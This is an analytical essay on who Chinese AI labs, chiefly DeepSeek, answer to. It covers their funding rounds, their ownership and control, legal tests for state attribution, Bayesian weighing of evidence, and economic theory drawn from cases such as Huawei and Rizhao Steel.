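# Who DeepSeek and other Chinese AI labs answer to: owners, the state and the labs' incentives

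## What DeepSeek is, and what it means to be accountable

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou that develops large language models. It publishes them with open weights, so anyone can download a model's parameters and run it. Liang Wenfeng, its chief executive, founded the company in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund in which he holds a large majority stake. DeepSeek became widely known in January 2025, when it released a model that rivalled OpenAI's ChatGPT. The chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a single day, according to David Barboza (2025) in *The Essential Database of Chinese Companies*. DeepSeek is still small, with about 400 employees in 2026.

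For its first three years, DeepSeek's only shareholders were Liang, his companies and his close associates, so it did not have to satisfy venture capitalists or a stock market. It may nevertheless have to satisfy the Chinese state, though observers disagree about how far it does. Some treat DeepSeek as a private research lab, others as a technological arm of the government.

### How the lab was paid for

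Liang studied artificial intelligence at Zhejiang University and then went into finance. In 2015 he co-founded High-Flyer, a quantitative fund, which trades using mathematical models. By 2021 it managed about 100 billion yuan, according to *The Madness of High-Flyer*, an interview with Liang (于, 2023). High-Flyer bought computing power earlier than most Chinese firms. Its first large cluster cost about 200 million yuan and held 1,100 graphics processors. The second cost 1 billion yuan and held about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Liang said that trading alone would have needed only a few cards. The rest were used for research, and DeepSeek started with that hardware.

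The money then came in roughly this order:

- In April 2023 High-Flyer announced that it would work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities. A month later it created DeepSeek as a separate research group, as Fortune (2025) reported. Liang told 于 that High-Flyer was "one of our funders" and that venture capital would be hard to get.
- In July 2024 Liang said that he had no short-term plans to raise money, in an interview that the newsletter ChinaTalk translated as ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. High-Flyer was still paying for everything.
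- In early 2025 the technology companies Tencent and Alibaba tried to invest and Liang declined, according to Nover, in *DeepSeek says no to outside investment*. State entities approached him too. Gülen (2025), in *Why DeepSeek's CEO is turning down millions in funding*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, found no indication that he had accepted.
- In June 2026 DeepSeek closed its first outside round, worth about 50 billion yuan. Liang put in about 20 billion of that himself, as Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reported. The other backers included Tencent, the battery maker CATL and, for a small sum, the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund (the national AI fund), a state investment fund.
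- In the autumn of 2026 a second round reportedly raised about 105.5 billion yuan. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) lists the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Telecom among the investors. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*, cites press reports that state capital supplied 27% of the round.

Together, the two rounds raised roughly 135 billion yuan from people other than Liang. That is more than a hundred times what High-Flyer spent on its larger cluster, so the lab's finances in late 2026 are very different from those of 2023.

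Before these rounds, DeepSeek had an owner but no outside shareholders. In January 2025 the company register listed two shareholders, a partnership in the city of Ningbo with 99% and Liang himself with 1% (Exovera, 2025). Liang and his colleagues were behind the partnership. Barboza, who co-founded the corporate-records company WireScreen, put Liang's total stake at 84%, and Gülen notes that people connected with High-Flyer held the rest. High-Flyer funded DeepSeek but was not one of the two registered shareholders, though press reports often say it owns the company, as Fan and Li (2026) do in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*. *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, estimates that Liang's combined holding was about 67.4% after the second round.

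### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens proposed defining accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences. Bovens wanted to map who oversees the European Union's institutions, and his definition is narrow enough to test, unlike the common use of "accountable" to mean "well behaved" or "open".

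Bovens includes consequences in his definition of accountability, though some scholars would leave them out. He argues that the possibility of a sanction, even one that is never used, distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. Consequences can include a fine, a veto over a decision, or a career ruined by bad publicity. The forum does not have to impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman can expose waste and leave parliament to act on it.

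The definition excludes transparency, consultation and some forms of control. An organisation can be transparent without being accountable, because no particular forum has to examine what it publishes. DeepSeek releases model weights and technical papers, which makes it more transparent than a lab with closed models, but this alone gives nobody the power to question it. Consultation informs a decision before it is made, whereas accountability concerns past conduct. Control is broader than accountability, since a ministry can direct a company through orders or subsidies without the company having to justify anything.

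Bovens wrote about public bodies, but his definition of accountability applies fairly easily to a company like DeepSeek because it concerns only a relation between two parties. His reasons for valuing accountability apply less well. He wanted citizens to be able to control their governments and to check abuses of power, and a forum that examines DeepSeek may serve neither purpose. For example, a censor who can summon a lab's managers, question them and punish them fully meets his definition of a forum. The public may therefore not benefit even if someone can hold DeepSeek to account.

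### Four possible forums

A company usually answers to its investors, but DeepSeek had no outside investors until June 2026. Its money came from High-Flyer, and by Barboza's figures Liang also held 85% of High-Flyer, so he was in effect funding DeepSeek himself. Liang does explain himself to the investors who have joined since. A source told Jiang that in an online meeting before the first round closed, Liang told them DeepSeek wanted to make its models more intelligent and had no interest in anything else.

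It is less clear what investors could do if they disliked the explanation. Nearly all of them invested without receiving votes; in the first round the national AI fund was the only exception, according to a report relayed by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. They could refuse to invest again, but demand for the second round was so strong that DeepSeek doubled its target. In July 2026 DeepSeek suspended that round, partly because online reports of Liang's remarks to investors had frustrated him, people familiar with the matter told Fan and Li. A lab that depended on its investors' approval would probably not have done that. A stock market listing could change the relationship more than either round did, since it would bring public shareholders and disclosure rules. DeepSeek has hired the brokerage CITIC Securities to prepare for a possible listing in Shanghai, according to AsiaOne's *China's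 DeepSeek hires dealmaker as CFO ahead of possible IPO* (2026).

Accountability is a more useful term for comparing labs if it requires two parties, one that must explain its conduct and another that can judge it and impose consequences. By that definition, a founder who answers only to himself is unaccountable, however conscientious he is. In an earlier chapter, Bovens (2005) allowed for "virtual" forums such as God or one's conscience, so Liang might also count as his own forum. He may well hold himself to demanding standards, but nobody else can observe his judgement of himself or enforce it.

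On paper, the party-state, meaning the Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs, meets Bovens's conditions most easily. Its agencies can question a company's managers, fine the company or close it without owning any shares. Liang had experienced this power before DeepSeek existed. Fortune reported that High-Flyer, like many Chinese quantitative traders, lost money after regulators cracked down on the industry. Having these powers does not establish whether officials actually make DeepSeek justify its decisions, or which ones, and some of the best-known evidence is weaker than it looks. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a republished Reuters profile, reports that Liang sat among academics, officials and heads of state conglomerates at a government symposium in January 2025. Officials had invited him to comment on government policy, which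 shows access and official esteem but did not oblige him to defend his own plans.

Users and foreign regulators have less power to hold DeepSeek to account inside China, but sometimes have strong power to do so outside it. Users can leave, but they cannot compel an explanation, and those who run downloaded weights on their own machines may never have paid DeepSeek anything. Bovens calls such relations social accountability but doubts that many of them fully qualify, because the power to judge and sanction is often missing. Foreign regulators can impose sanctions. Several governments have banned DeepSeek over data privacy, Gülen notes, but each ban applies only within that government's territory or offices.

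These forums also make conflicting demands, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. Satisfying a forum at home may hurt DeepSeek abroad. For example, Gülen points out that money from Chinese investors could deepen foreign suspicions about government access to data.

### Ownership, control, influence and obedience

Arguments about DeepSeek often offer a fact about one kind of tie as proof of another. Four need separating.

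Ownership is a claim on a company's value, while control is the power to decide what the company does. The same people usually have both, but a contract or a special class of shares can separate them. At MiniMax, another Chinese AI lab, the founder's vehicles held 22.7% of the shares after a July 2026 share sale, yet he controls the company through shares with extra votes, according to WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026). DeepSeek's second funding round is a more extreme case. A company that Liang controls manages the partnership through which the new investors came in. That company holds only 0.0001% of the partnership, according to 郑's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (2026).

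Influence is the ability to change a decision that someone else still makes. A large customer has it, as does an official who can speed up or delay a permit. If the company could not realistically refuse and withstand the consequences, the relationship is control, whatever the parties call it.

Obedience to general law means doing what the law demands of every firm in the same position. A chatbot company is obeying the law if it blocks certain topics because a published rule requires all chatbots in China to do so. If it blocks another topic because an official telephoned, and no rule requires it, the company is responding to influence or control. This distinction is harder to apply where a statute lets officials demand almost anything, because obeying the law and following officials' orders are then nearly the same.

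WireScreen concludes that asking whether a Chinese AI company is private or state-owned is too crude, and recommends asking who holds the economic interest and who holds the vote. Those questions are better, but they cover only ownership and control through shares, and a state can influence or command a firm without appearing in any ownership record.

### The Chinese authorities and three hypotheses

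"The Chinese state" is also too coarse a term for much of the evidence, because different bodies hold different powers over an AI lab:

- The Chinese Communist Party sets national policy, chooses senior officials and maintains branches or committees inside many private companies.
- The State Council is the central government's cabinet, which the premier heads.
- The National Development and Reform Commission is the State Council's planning agency; it directs industrial policy and helps to screen foreign investment for security risks.
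- The Ministry of Commerce oversees foreign trade, including controls on the export of technology.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the internet, including the chatbots that companies offer to the Chinese public.
- Zhejiang province, whose capital is Hangzhou, has its own government and Party committee, with authority over the area where DeepSeek and High-Flyer work.

Most claims about DeepSeek fit one of three hypotheses. It may be an independent firm that obeys the law, where Liang makes the decisions and officials receive what the rules require of any such company. It may be a private firm that the state can steer when it chooses, where Liang usually decides but officials can overrule him on any matter they care about enough. Or it may be an arm of the state that carries out the state's purposes under its direction, whoever owns it.

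Share percentages alone are not enough to choose between these hypotheses. DeepSeek could have been a state arm even when Liang's share was 84% in early 2025, and it need not be one because it took state money in the second round. An independent firm and a steerable one will behave differently only when Liang and the government want different things, so cooperation with officials on a shared goal, such as strong Chinese models, fits both. A steerable firm differs from a state arm in who sets its ordinary agenda of research, hiring and publication. The answer may also have changed over time, since DeepSeek lived on its founder's trading profits in 2023 and had China Mobile among its backers in late 2026.

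## Legal tests for a state arm, and how to weigh evidence

Courts and tribunals have often had to decide when a company counts as part of a state. Usually someone wants to hold the state liable for what the company did, impose duties on subsidised exports, or stop a government from buying the company's products. Three bodies of law are relevant to a Chinese AI lab, and each specifies what someone would have to prove. They set very different thresholds, and none was written to choose between the three hypotheses about DeepSeek.

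### When a state is responsible for a company's acts

The general rules are in the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The Commission is a United Nations body of lawyers that codifies international law. Its articles are not a treaty, but international courts rely on them heavily. Three of them could apply to a company:

- Article 4 covers organs of the state, such as ministries, courts and armies. One must prove that the entity has this status, normally under the country's own law.
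- Article 5 covers entities that are not organs but that the law empowers to exercise some governmental authority. An airline that carries out immigration checks for a government is an example. One must prove both that the law gave the company this authority and that the company was using it at the time, so the airline's ticket sales remain its own affair.
- Article 8 covers anyone who in fact acts "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" a state. It requires no formal status, but one must connect the instructions or control to the particular conduct.

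State ownership alone satisfies none of these tests. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) treats even a state-owned company as separate from the state unless the company exercises public powers or the state uses its ownership or control to bring about a particular result.

The meaning of "control" in Article 8 comes largely from *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), in which the International Court of Justice considered whether the United States was responsible for abuses by the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The court accepted that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras and helped choose their targets. It still declined to attribute the abuses to the United States, because Nicaragua had not shown that the United States had "effective control" of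 the operations in which the contras committed them. The court held the United States responsible only for its own conduct, including its support for the contras.

Some judges have found this standard too strict. In 1999 the appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal held in *Tadić* that "overall control" of an organised armed group was enough. The International Court of Justice rejected that view in 2007 and kept its own standard, which would be hard to meet for an AI lab. If a lab planted a back door in its software, evidence that the state had given the lab grants, chips and political support would not be enough to hold the state responsible. That would require evidence that officials ordered the back door or controlled the work that produced it.

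### The WTO's "public body"

A government can subsidise its exporters by paying them, or by having a company it controls sell them cheap steel. The World Trade Organization's agreement on subsidies therefore covers contributions from a government or "any public body", but it does not define that term. The US Department of Commerce treated Chinese suppliers of steel and other inputs as public bodies mainly because the state held most of their shares, and a WTO panel agreed that government control was the test.

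The Appellate Body, then the WTO's highest tribunal, overturned this in *United States* (2011), also known as DS379. It held that a public body must be an entity that "possesses, exercises or is vested with governmental authority". Majority ownership may be evidence of that authority but cannot prove it on its own. Even the panel had accepted that government ownership does not always lead to government control, according to a trade-law blog post, *The Appellate Body and the Meaning of "Public Body"* (2011).

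State-owned companies can pass this test. In the same case, the Appellate Body upheld Commerce's finding that China's state-owned commercial banks were public bodies. The banks, like the steel suppliers, were mostly state-owned, but Commerce also had evidence about what the banks did and who ran them. Chinese banking law required them to lend under the guidance of state industrial policy, and the government and the Party had a large role in choosing their chief executives.

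This definition remains controversial. In a related dispute before the WTO Appellate Body (2019), one member dissented, calling the 2011 definition "the original mistake" and arguing that governmental authority was one way to identify a public body but not the only one. The majority kept the test. In a passage that Third World Network reproduces, it directed investigators to the entity's core characteristics and its relationship with the government. Once they establish that an entity is a public body, its conduct counts as the state's, and they need not link each transaction to a government function. Article 8, by contrast, requires proof of the link for every act.

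### What makes a "Chinese military company"

Section 1260H of a 2021 US defence law requires the Secretary of Defense to publish a yearly list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. Listed companies cannot contract with the Department of Defense, and many private customers avoid them too.

The definition is much broader than its name suggests, and a company can meet it without taking orders from the army. *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, sets out two routes onto the list. The first is a tie to the army, the security services or any of several civilian bodies, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and SASAC, the agency that supervises the central government's state-owned companies. The tie can be ownership, control, agency or, since December 2024, affiliation,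 which Congress defined as being "in close formal or informal association". The second route is for "military-civil fusion contributors" to China's defence industry, which include companies that knowingly receive certain kinds of state assistance.

The Department also needs relatively little evidence. The drone maker DJI challenged its listing. In September 2025 a district judge found no adequate proof that the Communist Party owned DJI but upheld the listing on another ground, according to the law firm White & Case. On appeal, the court accepted limited evidence of state assistance in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026). China's National Development and Reform Commission had recognised DJI as a "National Enterprise Technology Center", a status that 1,636 organisations held. A news article described the subsidies and tax breaks that such centres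 enjoy. The Department inferred that DJI was receiving them, and the court found the inference reasonable.

DJI pointed out that Nokia Bell, Volkswagen and Nissan had the same status and were not on the list. The court answered that the Department did not have to investigate every similar company before listing one. The Department had also found that DJI "contributes" to the Chinese defence industry, but the appeals court sent that finding back to the district court because the Department had blacked out its entire explanation.

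Judges uphold such findings if a reasonable person could accept the evidence, even if they might have decided differently themselves. A listing that survives in court is therefore weaker evidence than a verdict in an ordinary trial. Four days after the DJI decision, Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, held that the Department should have shown Hesai, a maker of laser sensors, the unclassified evidence against it and let it reply before listing it. Listings may become somewhat better evidence in future, because companies that get this chance can correct errors early.

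The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) lists Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent but not DeepSeek, and gives very short reasons for its listings. Its whole justification for listing Tencent is that the company "is indirectly affiliated with the PLA", the Chinese army.

### One lab, different results

Imagine a lab whose founder holds 80% of the shares and all of the votes. A SASAC-owned telecoms operator holds 3% of the shares, without votes. The lab runs a research centre with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and sells American customers access to its models. A security ministry orders the lab in writing to copy one foreign customer's conversations, and the lab complies.

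| Test | Result | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 4 and 5 | Fails | No law makes the lab a state organ or gives it governmental authority |
| Article 8 | Passes for the copied conversations, fails for everything else | The ministry ordered this act and no other |
| WTO public body | Fails | A small stake and a single order do not amount to governmental authority |
| Section 1260H | Probably passes | The research centre is a close association with a ministry that the law names |

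Without the security ministry's order, the lab would not meet the Article 8 test at all, and the other results would stay the same. Without the research centre, the Section 1260H result would depend on the operator's 3% stake. The Department might call that stake indirect ownership by SASAC, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted that another judge had read the statute to require "some level of control" before a shareholding counts. Even a 60% stake would not automatically make the lab a public body under WTO law.

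A US agency's listing of a company therefore doesn't establish that the company is an arm of the state. An independent firm that obeys the law could meet the Section 1260H definition through a research partnership. A private firm that officials occasionally steer could meet Article 8 on those occasions. The hypothesis that DeepSeek is a state arm goes further than Article 8 because it concerns who directs the lab's ordinary work, not just a single act.

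### Likelihood ratios

A legal test gives a yes or a no. Someone who is unsure about DeepSeek needs something else, namely a way to judge how far each new finding should change their mind. A likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of a finding if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if another is true:

likelihood ratio = P(finding | hypothesis A) ÷ P(finding | hypothesis B)

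Under Bayes' rule, the new odds are the odds before the finding multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 50 changes the odds a great deal, while a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, however striking the finding is.

All the numbers in the next table are invented to show the method. They are for two findings about a lab that has just become famous. The first is that officials invited its founder to meet the premier. The second is a document showing that officials ordered the lab to act against its own interest when no law required it to, and that the lab secretly obeyed.

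| | Independent firm | Steerable firm | State arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Chance of an invitation, if this is true | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Probability after the invitation | 39% | 39% | 22% |
| Chance that such a document surfaces, if this is true | 0.1% | 2% | 5% |
| Probability after both findings | 2% | 41% | 57% |

The invitation is almost no evidence that the lab is a state arm. A premier who wants to hear from the technology industry will probably invite the founder of its most famous lab, whoever controls it. Putting the chance of an invitation at 90% for a state arm and 80% for an independent firm gives a likelihood ratio of 90 ÷ 80, or 1.125.

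The document has a ratio of 50 between the same two hypotheses, because an independent firm would hardly ever do this. The remaining 0.1% allows for a forgery or a misreading. The document is much weaker evidence for distinguishing a state arm from a steerable firm, with a ratio of only 2.5, because a steerable firm also gives way when officials care enough.

Such a document rarely surfaces whether or not the lab is a state arm, so failing to find one is weak evidence of independence. On these numbers, the chance that no document surfaces is 99.9% if the lab is independent and 95% if it is a state arm. The ratio is about 0.95, so finding no document lowers the odds of a state arm by only about 5%. It would be stronger evidence if investigators had searched the lab's files thoroughly, because they would probably have found any order that existed.

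People can reasonably disagree about all of these inputs, and real cases do not come with percentages. The method is still useful because it requires asking how likely a finding would be if the lab were independent, a question accusers often skip. DJI's technology-centre status, for example, was enough to support a legal finding of state assistance. But 1,636 organisations held that status, and if DJI was right about Volkswagen and Nissan, even foreign carmakers' operations could get it. Its likelihood ratio as evidence that a company is an arm of the state must therefore be close to 1.

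### Findings with a common cause

We can multiply likelihood ratios only if the findings are independent, meaning that once we assume a hypothesis is true, learning one finding does not make the next more likely. Ten independent findings as weak as the premier's invitation would together more than triple the odds of a state arm (1.125 to the tenth power is about 3.2). But suppose the ten findings, including the invitation, a provincial award and a flattering report on state television, all resulted from the lab releasing a very successful model. Once we know the first, we would expect the other nine about equally whoever controls the lab, so the combined ratio stays close to 1.125.

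Findings can also depend on each other because they come from one source. The case of WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that does research for drug makers, shows how badly this can go. The Department of Defense put it on the Section 1260H list in June 2026 and told the court that it had three independent findings, each sufficient alone. The court went through them in August:

- The Department had reported that a fund linked to a state aerospace company owned 5.32% of WuXi, and it cited two web posts. Both described the same holding from 2019, and both gave 5.32% as the share of the fund's portfolio that was in WuXi stock. By WuXi's own calculation, the fund held about 0.001% of the company, worth roughly $200,000.
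- The Department had reported that WuXi conducted studies with five universities under a defence agency's supervision. All of this came from one Chinese government table of approved clinical studies, which listed WuXi or its subsidiaries only as a "third-party laboratory".
- The Department had reported a study with an army hospital. This was one more row in the same table, misread in the same way.

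The second and third findings were therefore either both valid or both invalid. The court added that the table also included the University of Michigan, as the applicant for a study at a hospital affiliated with one of the same universities. By the Department's logic, the court said, Michigan would be a Chinese military company too. It found the listing probably unlawful and temporarily blocked it. *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order* (Zhang, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported that the Department took WuXi off the list in November "without prejudice to relisting".

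News coverage of DeepSeek has a similar weakness. Many articles about its ties to officials and investors retell a single report by Reuters or The Wall Street Journal. Together, they are no stronger as evidence than the original report.

### From a register to control: the Huawei dispute

Claims about who controls a Chinese company often start from its entry in the company register. The best-known precedent is a dispute over Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker, which has long said its employees own it. Balding and Clarke (2019), in *Who Owns Huawei?*, checked this against public records, court cases and Chinese media reports. A holding company owned all of the operating company. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, held about 1% of the holding company, and a "trade union committee" held the rest. Employees had what Huawei called shares, but Balding and Clarke argued that these were at most contractual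 rights in a profit-sharing scheme, because members of a Chinese trade union have no right to the union's assets.

Balding and Clarke then went further, writing that Huawei might "be deemed effectively state-owned" if the committee's stake was genuine and the committee worked as trade unions generally do in China. Chinese unions belong to a national federation that the Communist Party leads, so the inference had some basis. But Balding and Clarke also wrote that they knew nothing about the committee's internal procedures, or about who its members were and how they were chosen.

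Huawei held a press conference to rebut the paper, as Li reported in the South China Morning Post. It said the union was only a legal vehicle for the employee scheme and did not run the business. Chinese law allows a limited company at most 50 shareholders, so a firm with tens of thousands of participating employees has to register their holdings in some other name. Pekingnology's *Who Really Owns Huawei?* objected that the two professors had admitted lacking the information and then made a bold assumption anyway. Clarke later acknowledged that the suggestion of state ownership was hypothetical and depended on the union exercising control rights of its own.

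Other people who repeated the argument tended to drop its conditions. Written evidence published by the UK Parliament refers readers to Balding and Clarke, and describes calling Huawei a private enterprise as "fundamentally false and misleading". It also quotes Huawei's board secretary, who had conceded to journalists that employees "don't directly hold the shares of the company". That concession supports the claim that employees are not the legal owners, but it does not show that the state owns Huawei.

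NCEO, an American employee-ownership organisation, read the paper quite differently. In *Is Huawei Really Employee Owned?* (2019), it took the paper to show that employees held 99% of the value of Huawei's equity but had no control over the company. That reading left open who did control it.

Balding and Clarke's claims about the register were well supported, and so, it seems, was their claim that employees lack control. The argument for state control also requires evidence that the union committee answers to the Party-led federation and that somebody uses this relationship to direct Huawei's decisions. A register cannot establish either. The 50-shareholder limit also gives an independent company an ordinary reason to adopt such a structure, which makes the union's 99% stake weaker evidence of state control. Minutes showing that the committee or the federation had overruled Ren on a business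 decision would have been far stronger evidence, but Balding and Clarke had nothing of that kind.

Liang's majority stake in DeepSeek does not by itself show that he was free of the state. That conclusion also needs evidence about decisions. With DeepSeek, people are more likely to infer independence from ownership than to make the opposite mistake.

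## What economic theory and studies of other Chinese firms predict

DeepSeek's ownership changed sharply in 2026. Economic theory predicts, under stated assumptions, how such a change should affect a founder's decisions, but it supports two opposite predictions about a lab without outside investors. Economists and legal scholars have studied thousands of other Chinese companies, and their work provides some evidence on how common state ties are among private firms and what effects those ties have. That evidence resolves only part of the disagreement between the two predictions.

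### The principal-agent problem

A principal relies on an agent to act for them, as shareholders rely on a chief executive. The agent usually knows more about the work than the principal does and wants somewhat different things, so the principal has to monitor the agent, pay for good behaviour or accept some losses. Economists call these expenses and losses agency costs.

State ownership can make the problem worse. *Beyond Ownership* (Milhaupt and Zheng, 2015) points out that an official has to monitor the manager of a state company, and someone else has to monitor the official. In China this chain never reaches a real owner, because the citizens who own state companies in theory are too scattered and powerless to supervise anyone.

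When a founder owns the whole company, principal and agent are the same person, which was roughly DeepSeek's position until June 2026. But a regulator or a large customer can reward and punish him without owning any of the company, so he may still have several principals, which economists call common agency. If the principals want the same thing, each may leave the monitoring to the others. If they want different things, each has to offer or threaten enough to outweigh the rest. The agent can sometimes play them off against each other, for example by telling officials that his shareholders would vote him down.

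The Chinese state may consist of several principals with different goals. A planning agency might want the whole world to adopt Chinese models, while the commerce ministry wants to keep the best technology at home. A lab that answers to both could have more freedom than it would under a single authority, or it could offend one of them whatever it did.

### A worked example

Suppose a founder must choose between a closed and an open release of a new model. In this invented example, the closed release would earn the company 100 million yuan. The open release would earn only 40 million, because other firms could run the model without paying. But publishing openly is worth 70 million yuan to the founder personally, because he likes doing it.

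The table shows what each choice is worth to the founder. When investors own 40% of the company, he gets 60% of the profit and bears 60% of any loss.

| Situation | Closed release | Open release | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| He owns everything and nobody presses him | 100 | 40 + 70 = 110 | Open |
| Investors own 40% but have no power over him | 60 | 24 + 70 = 94 | Open |
| Investors own 40% and would dismiss him for an open release, costing him 50 | 60 | 94 − 50 = 44 | Closed |
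| He owns everything, and officials would make an open release cost the company 30 | 100 | 110 − 30 = 80 | Closed |
| Investors own 40% without power, and officials make the same threat | 60 | 94 − 18 = 76 | Open |
| Investors would dismiss him for an open release, and officials would make a closed one cost the company 30 | 60 − 18 = 42 | 44 | Open |

Selling shares without votes makes this founder keener on the open release. His preference for it grows from 10 to 34, because the investors now bear 40% of the lost profit. Outside investors push a lab towards profit only if they have power over the founder, such as the power to dismiss him or refuse him money he needs. Nearly all of DeepSeek's investors got no votes.

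Officials need little leverage to change a sole owner's mind. He prefers the open release by only 10, so threatening him with a loss of more than 10 is enough. A grant of 30 for a closed release would also persuade him.

Officials may not have to make the threat. If the founder thinks there is a one in ten chance that an open release would lose him 200, his expected loss is 20, and he may close the model without being ordered to. There would then be no written order for an investigator to find. If officials wanted the open release, they would not need to act, and an outsider would see the same decision a completely free founder would have made.

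Once investors own 40%, the same threat to the company fails, because the founder bears only 18 of the 30. Officials would have to threaten a loss of about 57 to change his choice. In the last row, investors favor the closed release and officials oppose it, and the officials' threat is just large enough to prevent it. If they could impose a loss of only 20, he would choose the closed release.

### Two rival predictions

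One prediction is that a lab without outside investors is freer from both shareholders and the state. Nobody can dismiss the founder for ignoring profit, and officials have one less way to influence the company. The added freedom from officials may be large in China, where the state owns much of the investment capital. Lin and Puchniak, in *Institutional Investors in China*, describe the Communist Party as the architect of the country's institutional investors and their direct or indirect controller. A founder who takes money from such investors could therefore have one more official to answer to.

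The opposite prediction is that such a lab is more exposed to the state, because no powerful shareholder shares the losses or has its own reasons to resist, and officials need to persuade or frighten only one person. A founder with strong shareholders can say that the decision is not his alone. That excuse works best if the shareholders have votes, want something different from the officials and do not depend on the state. In the example, investors with votes want the closed release, so if officials want it too, the investors add to the pressure on the founder.

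Both predictions imply that a lab without investors will follow its founder's tastes at the expense of profit, so evidence that DeepSeek gives away valuable models does little to distinguish them. The predictions differ only when the founder and the state want different things. A useful test would compare how labs with and without strong outside shareholders respond when officials make the same unwelcome demand of both.

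In a fairly similar case from another industry, outside shareholders delayed the state by four months. In January 2017 the state-controlled company Tianjin Real Estate Development asked its shareholders to write the Party's role into its charter. Lin and Milhaupt (2021), in *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?*, report that the proposal failed to get the two-thirds majority that Chinese company law requires. SASAC, the agency that supervises state companies, then suspended such amendments wherever the state held less than two thirds of the shares. The company tried again in May, and the proposal passed almost unanimously.

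The other case went worse for the owner. Du Shuanghua ran Rizhao Steel, a growing private steelmaker in Shandong province, and the provincial government wanted a state-owned rival to take it over. According to Milhaupt and Zheng, Du objected repeatedly and moved 30% of the company's assets into a firm listed in Hong Kong. The state-owned rival still acquired 67% of Rizhao in 2009. Milhaupt and Zheng suggest that Rizhao may have been an easier target because Du's political posts were all in neighbouring Hebei. If so, political ties in Shandong might have protected him better than public shareholders did.

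### The case that ownership says little about control

Both predictions assume that it matters who owns a company. Milhaupt and Zheng argue that in China it matters much less than outsiders think. In their view the state has less control over state-owned companies than its shareholdings suggest, and more control over private ones.

Their examples show how weak control over state-owned companies can be. In March 2010 SASAC ordered 78 central state-owned groups to leave the property business. By December 2012 fewer than a quarter had complied, and many had expanded their property holdings. SASAC also planned to fold about two dozen smaller groups into a new holding company. A year after it opened, the holding company had acquired only one of them. State bodies held 51% of the shares in the parent company of ZTE, a telecoms equipment maker, but had handed management by contract to the private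 minority shareholders in return for a guaranteed minimum profit.

Private companies sometimes obeyed officials who held no shares in them and had doubtful legal authority. In 2010, when China's main cooking oil producers wanted to raise prices, the National Development and Reform Commission called in their executives and told them to freeze prices for four months. The producers complied, although by law the Commission could fix the prices of only a short list of goods. It used much the same method on two state-owned liquor makers that had set minimum resale prices. Instead of using the state's seats on their boards, it summoned the executives as a regulator and warned them that they were breaking competition law.

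Milhaupt and Zheng attribute this pattern to what they call capture. Large companies of every kind prosper by staying close to the state, which gives them cheap credit, licences and subsidies. Geely, a private carmaker, received $141 million in subsidies in 2011, more than half of its net profit. Milhaupt and Zheng also found that the founders or controllers of 95 of China's 100 largest private companies were or had been members of party-state organisations such as people's congresses, the Chinese legislatures. Eight of the ten largest internet companies had similar connections.

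Other scholars give the Party a more forceful role. Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai argue in *Party-state capitalism in China* that the Party now puts its political survival ahead of economic development, and increasingly uses its power to discipline private capital. The best-known example is probably Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate. Ant was private, very successful and well connected, but the authorities stopped its $39 billion listing in November 2020 and made it restructure.

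If companies capture the state, success should bring a lab favours and some say over policy, but if the Party disciplines capital, success also makes the lab a bigger target. In another article, *China's Political Economy and International Backlash* (2022), Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai add that changes in China's economic model have led foreign governments to treat its companies as a security problem. This could leave a private lab more dependent on Beijing, because a lab that loses foreign customers or suppliers over its suspected ties to the state will need more domestic support.

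There are several objections to the "beyond ownership" thesis:

- The evidence consists largely of chosen examples. For every cooking oil producer that obeyed, there may be others that quietly refused, and Milhaupt and Zheng call their own evidence on state-owned companies circumstantial.
- Political posts are weak evidence of control, for much the same reason as an invitation to meet the premier. Milhaupt and Zheng describe the powers of these bodies as largely symbolic. They also suggest that founders without a post may have kept their connections informal to avoid suspicion, as they think Huawei's founder did. If having a post and lacking one both count as signs of a connection, neither is informative.
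- Regulation can explain some of the discipline. The authorities said that Ant posed risks to consumers and competition, and a government with no wish to control private companies might also have worried about a lender of that size.
- A state that can overrule a private company on one matter may leave it alone on most others. Milhaupt and Zheng accept this, and say that the government does not have "unbridled control" over private firms.

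The thesis makes a convincing case against inferring who controls a company from its shareholder list, but a much less convincing case that ownership makes little difference. Charter data from thousands of companies allow a better test of whether ownership matters.

### Party clauses in company charters

In 2015 the Party and the State Council began a campaign to write the Party's role into the charters of state-owned companies. SASAC issued model clauses in 2017. Some were symbolic, such as a promise to follow the Party's constitution. Others could change how a company worked by requiring the board to consult the internal party committee before major decisions or letting the Party nominate managers. The campaign did not cover private companies until December 2019.

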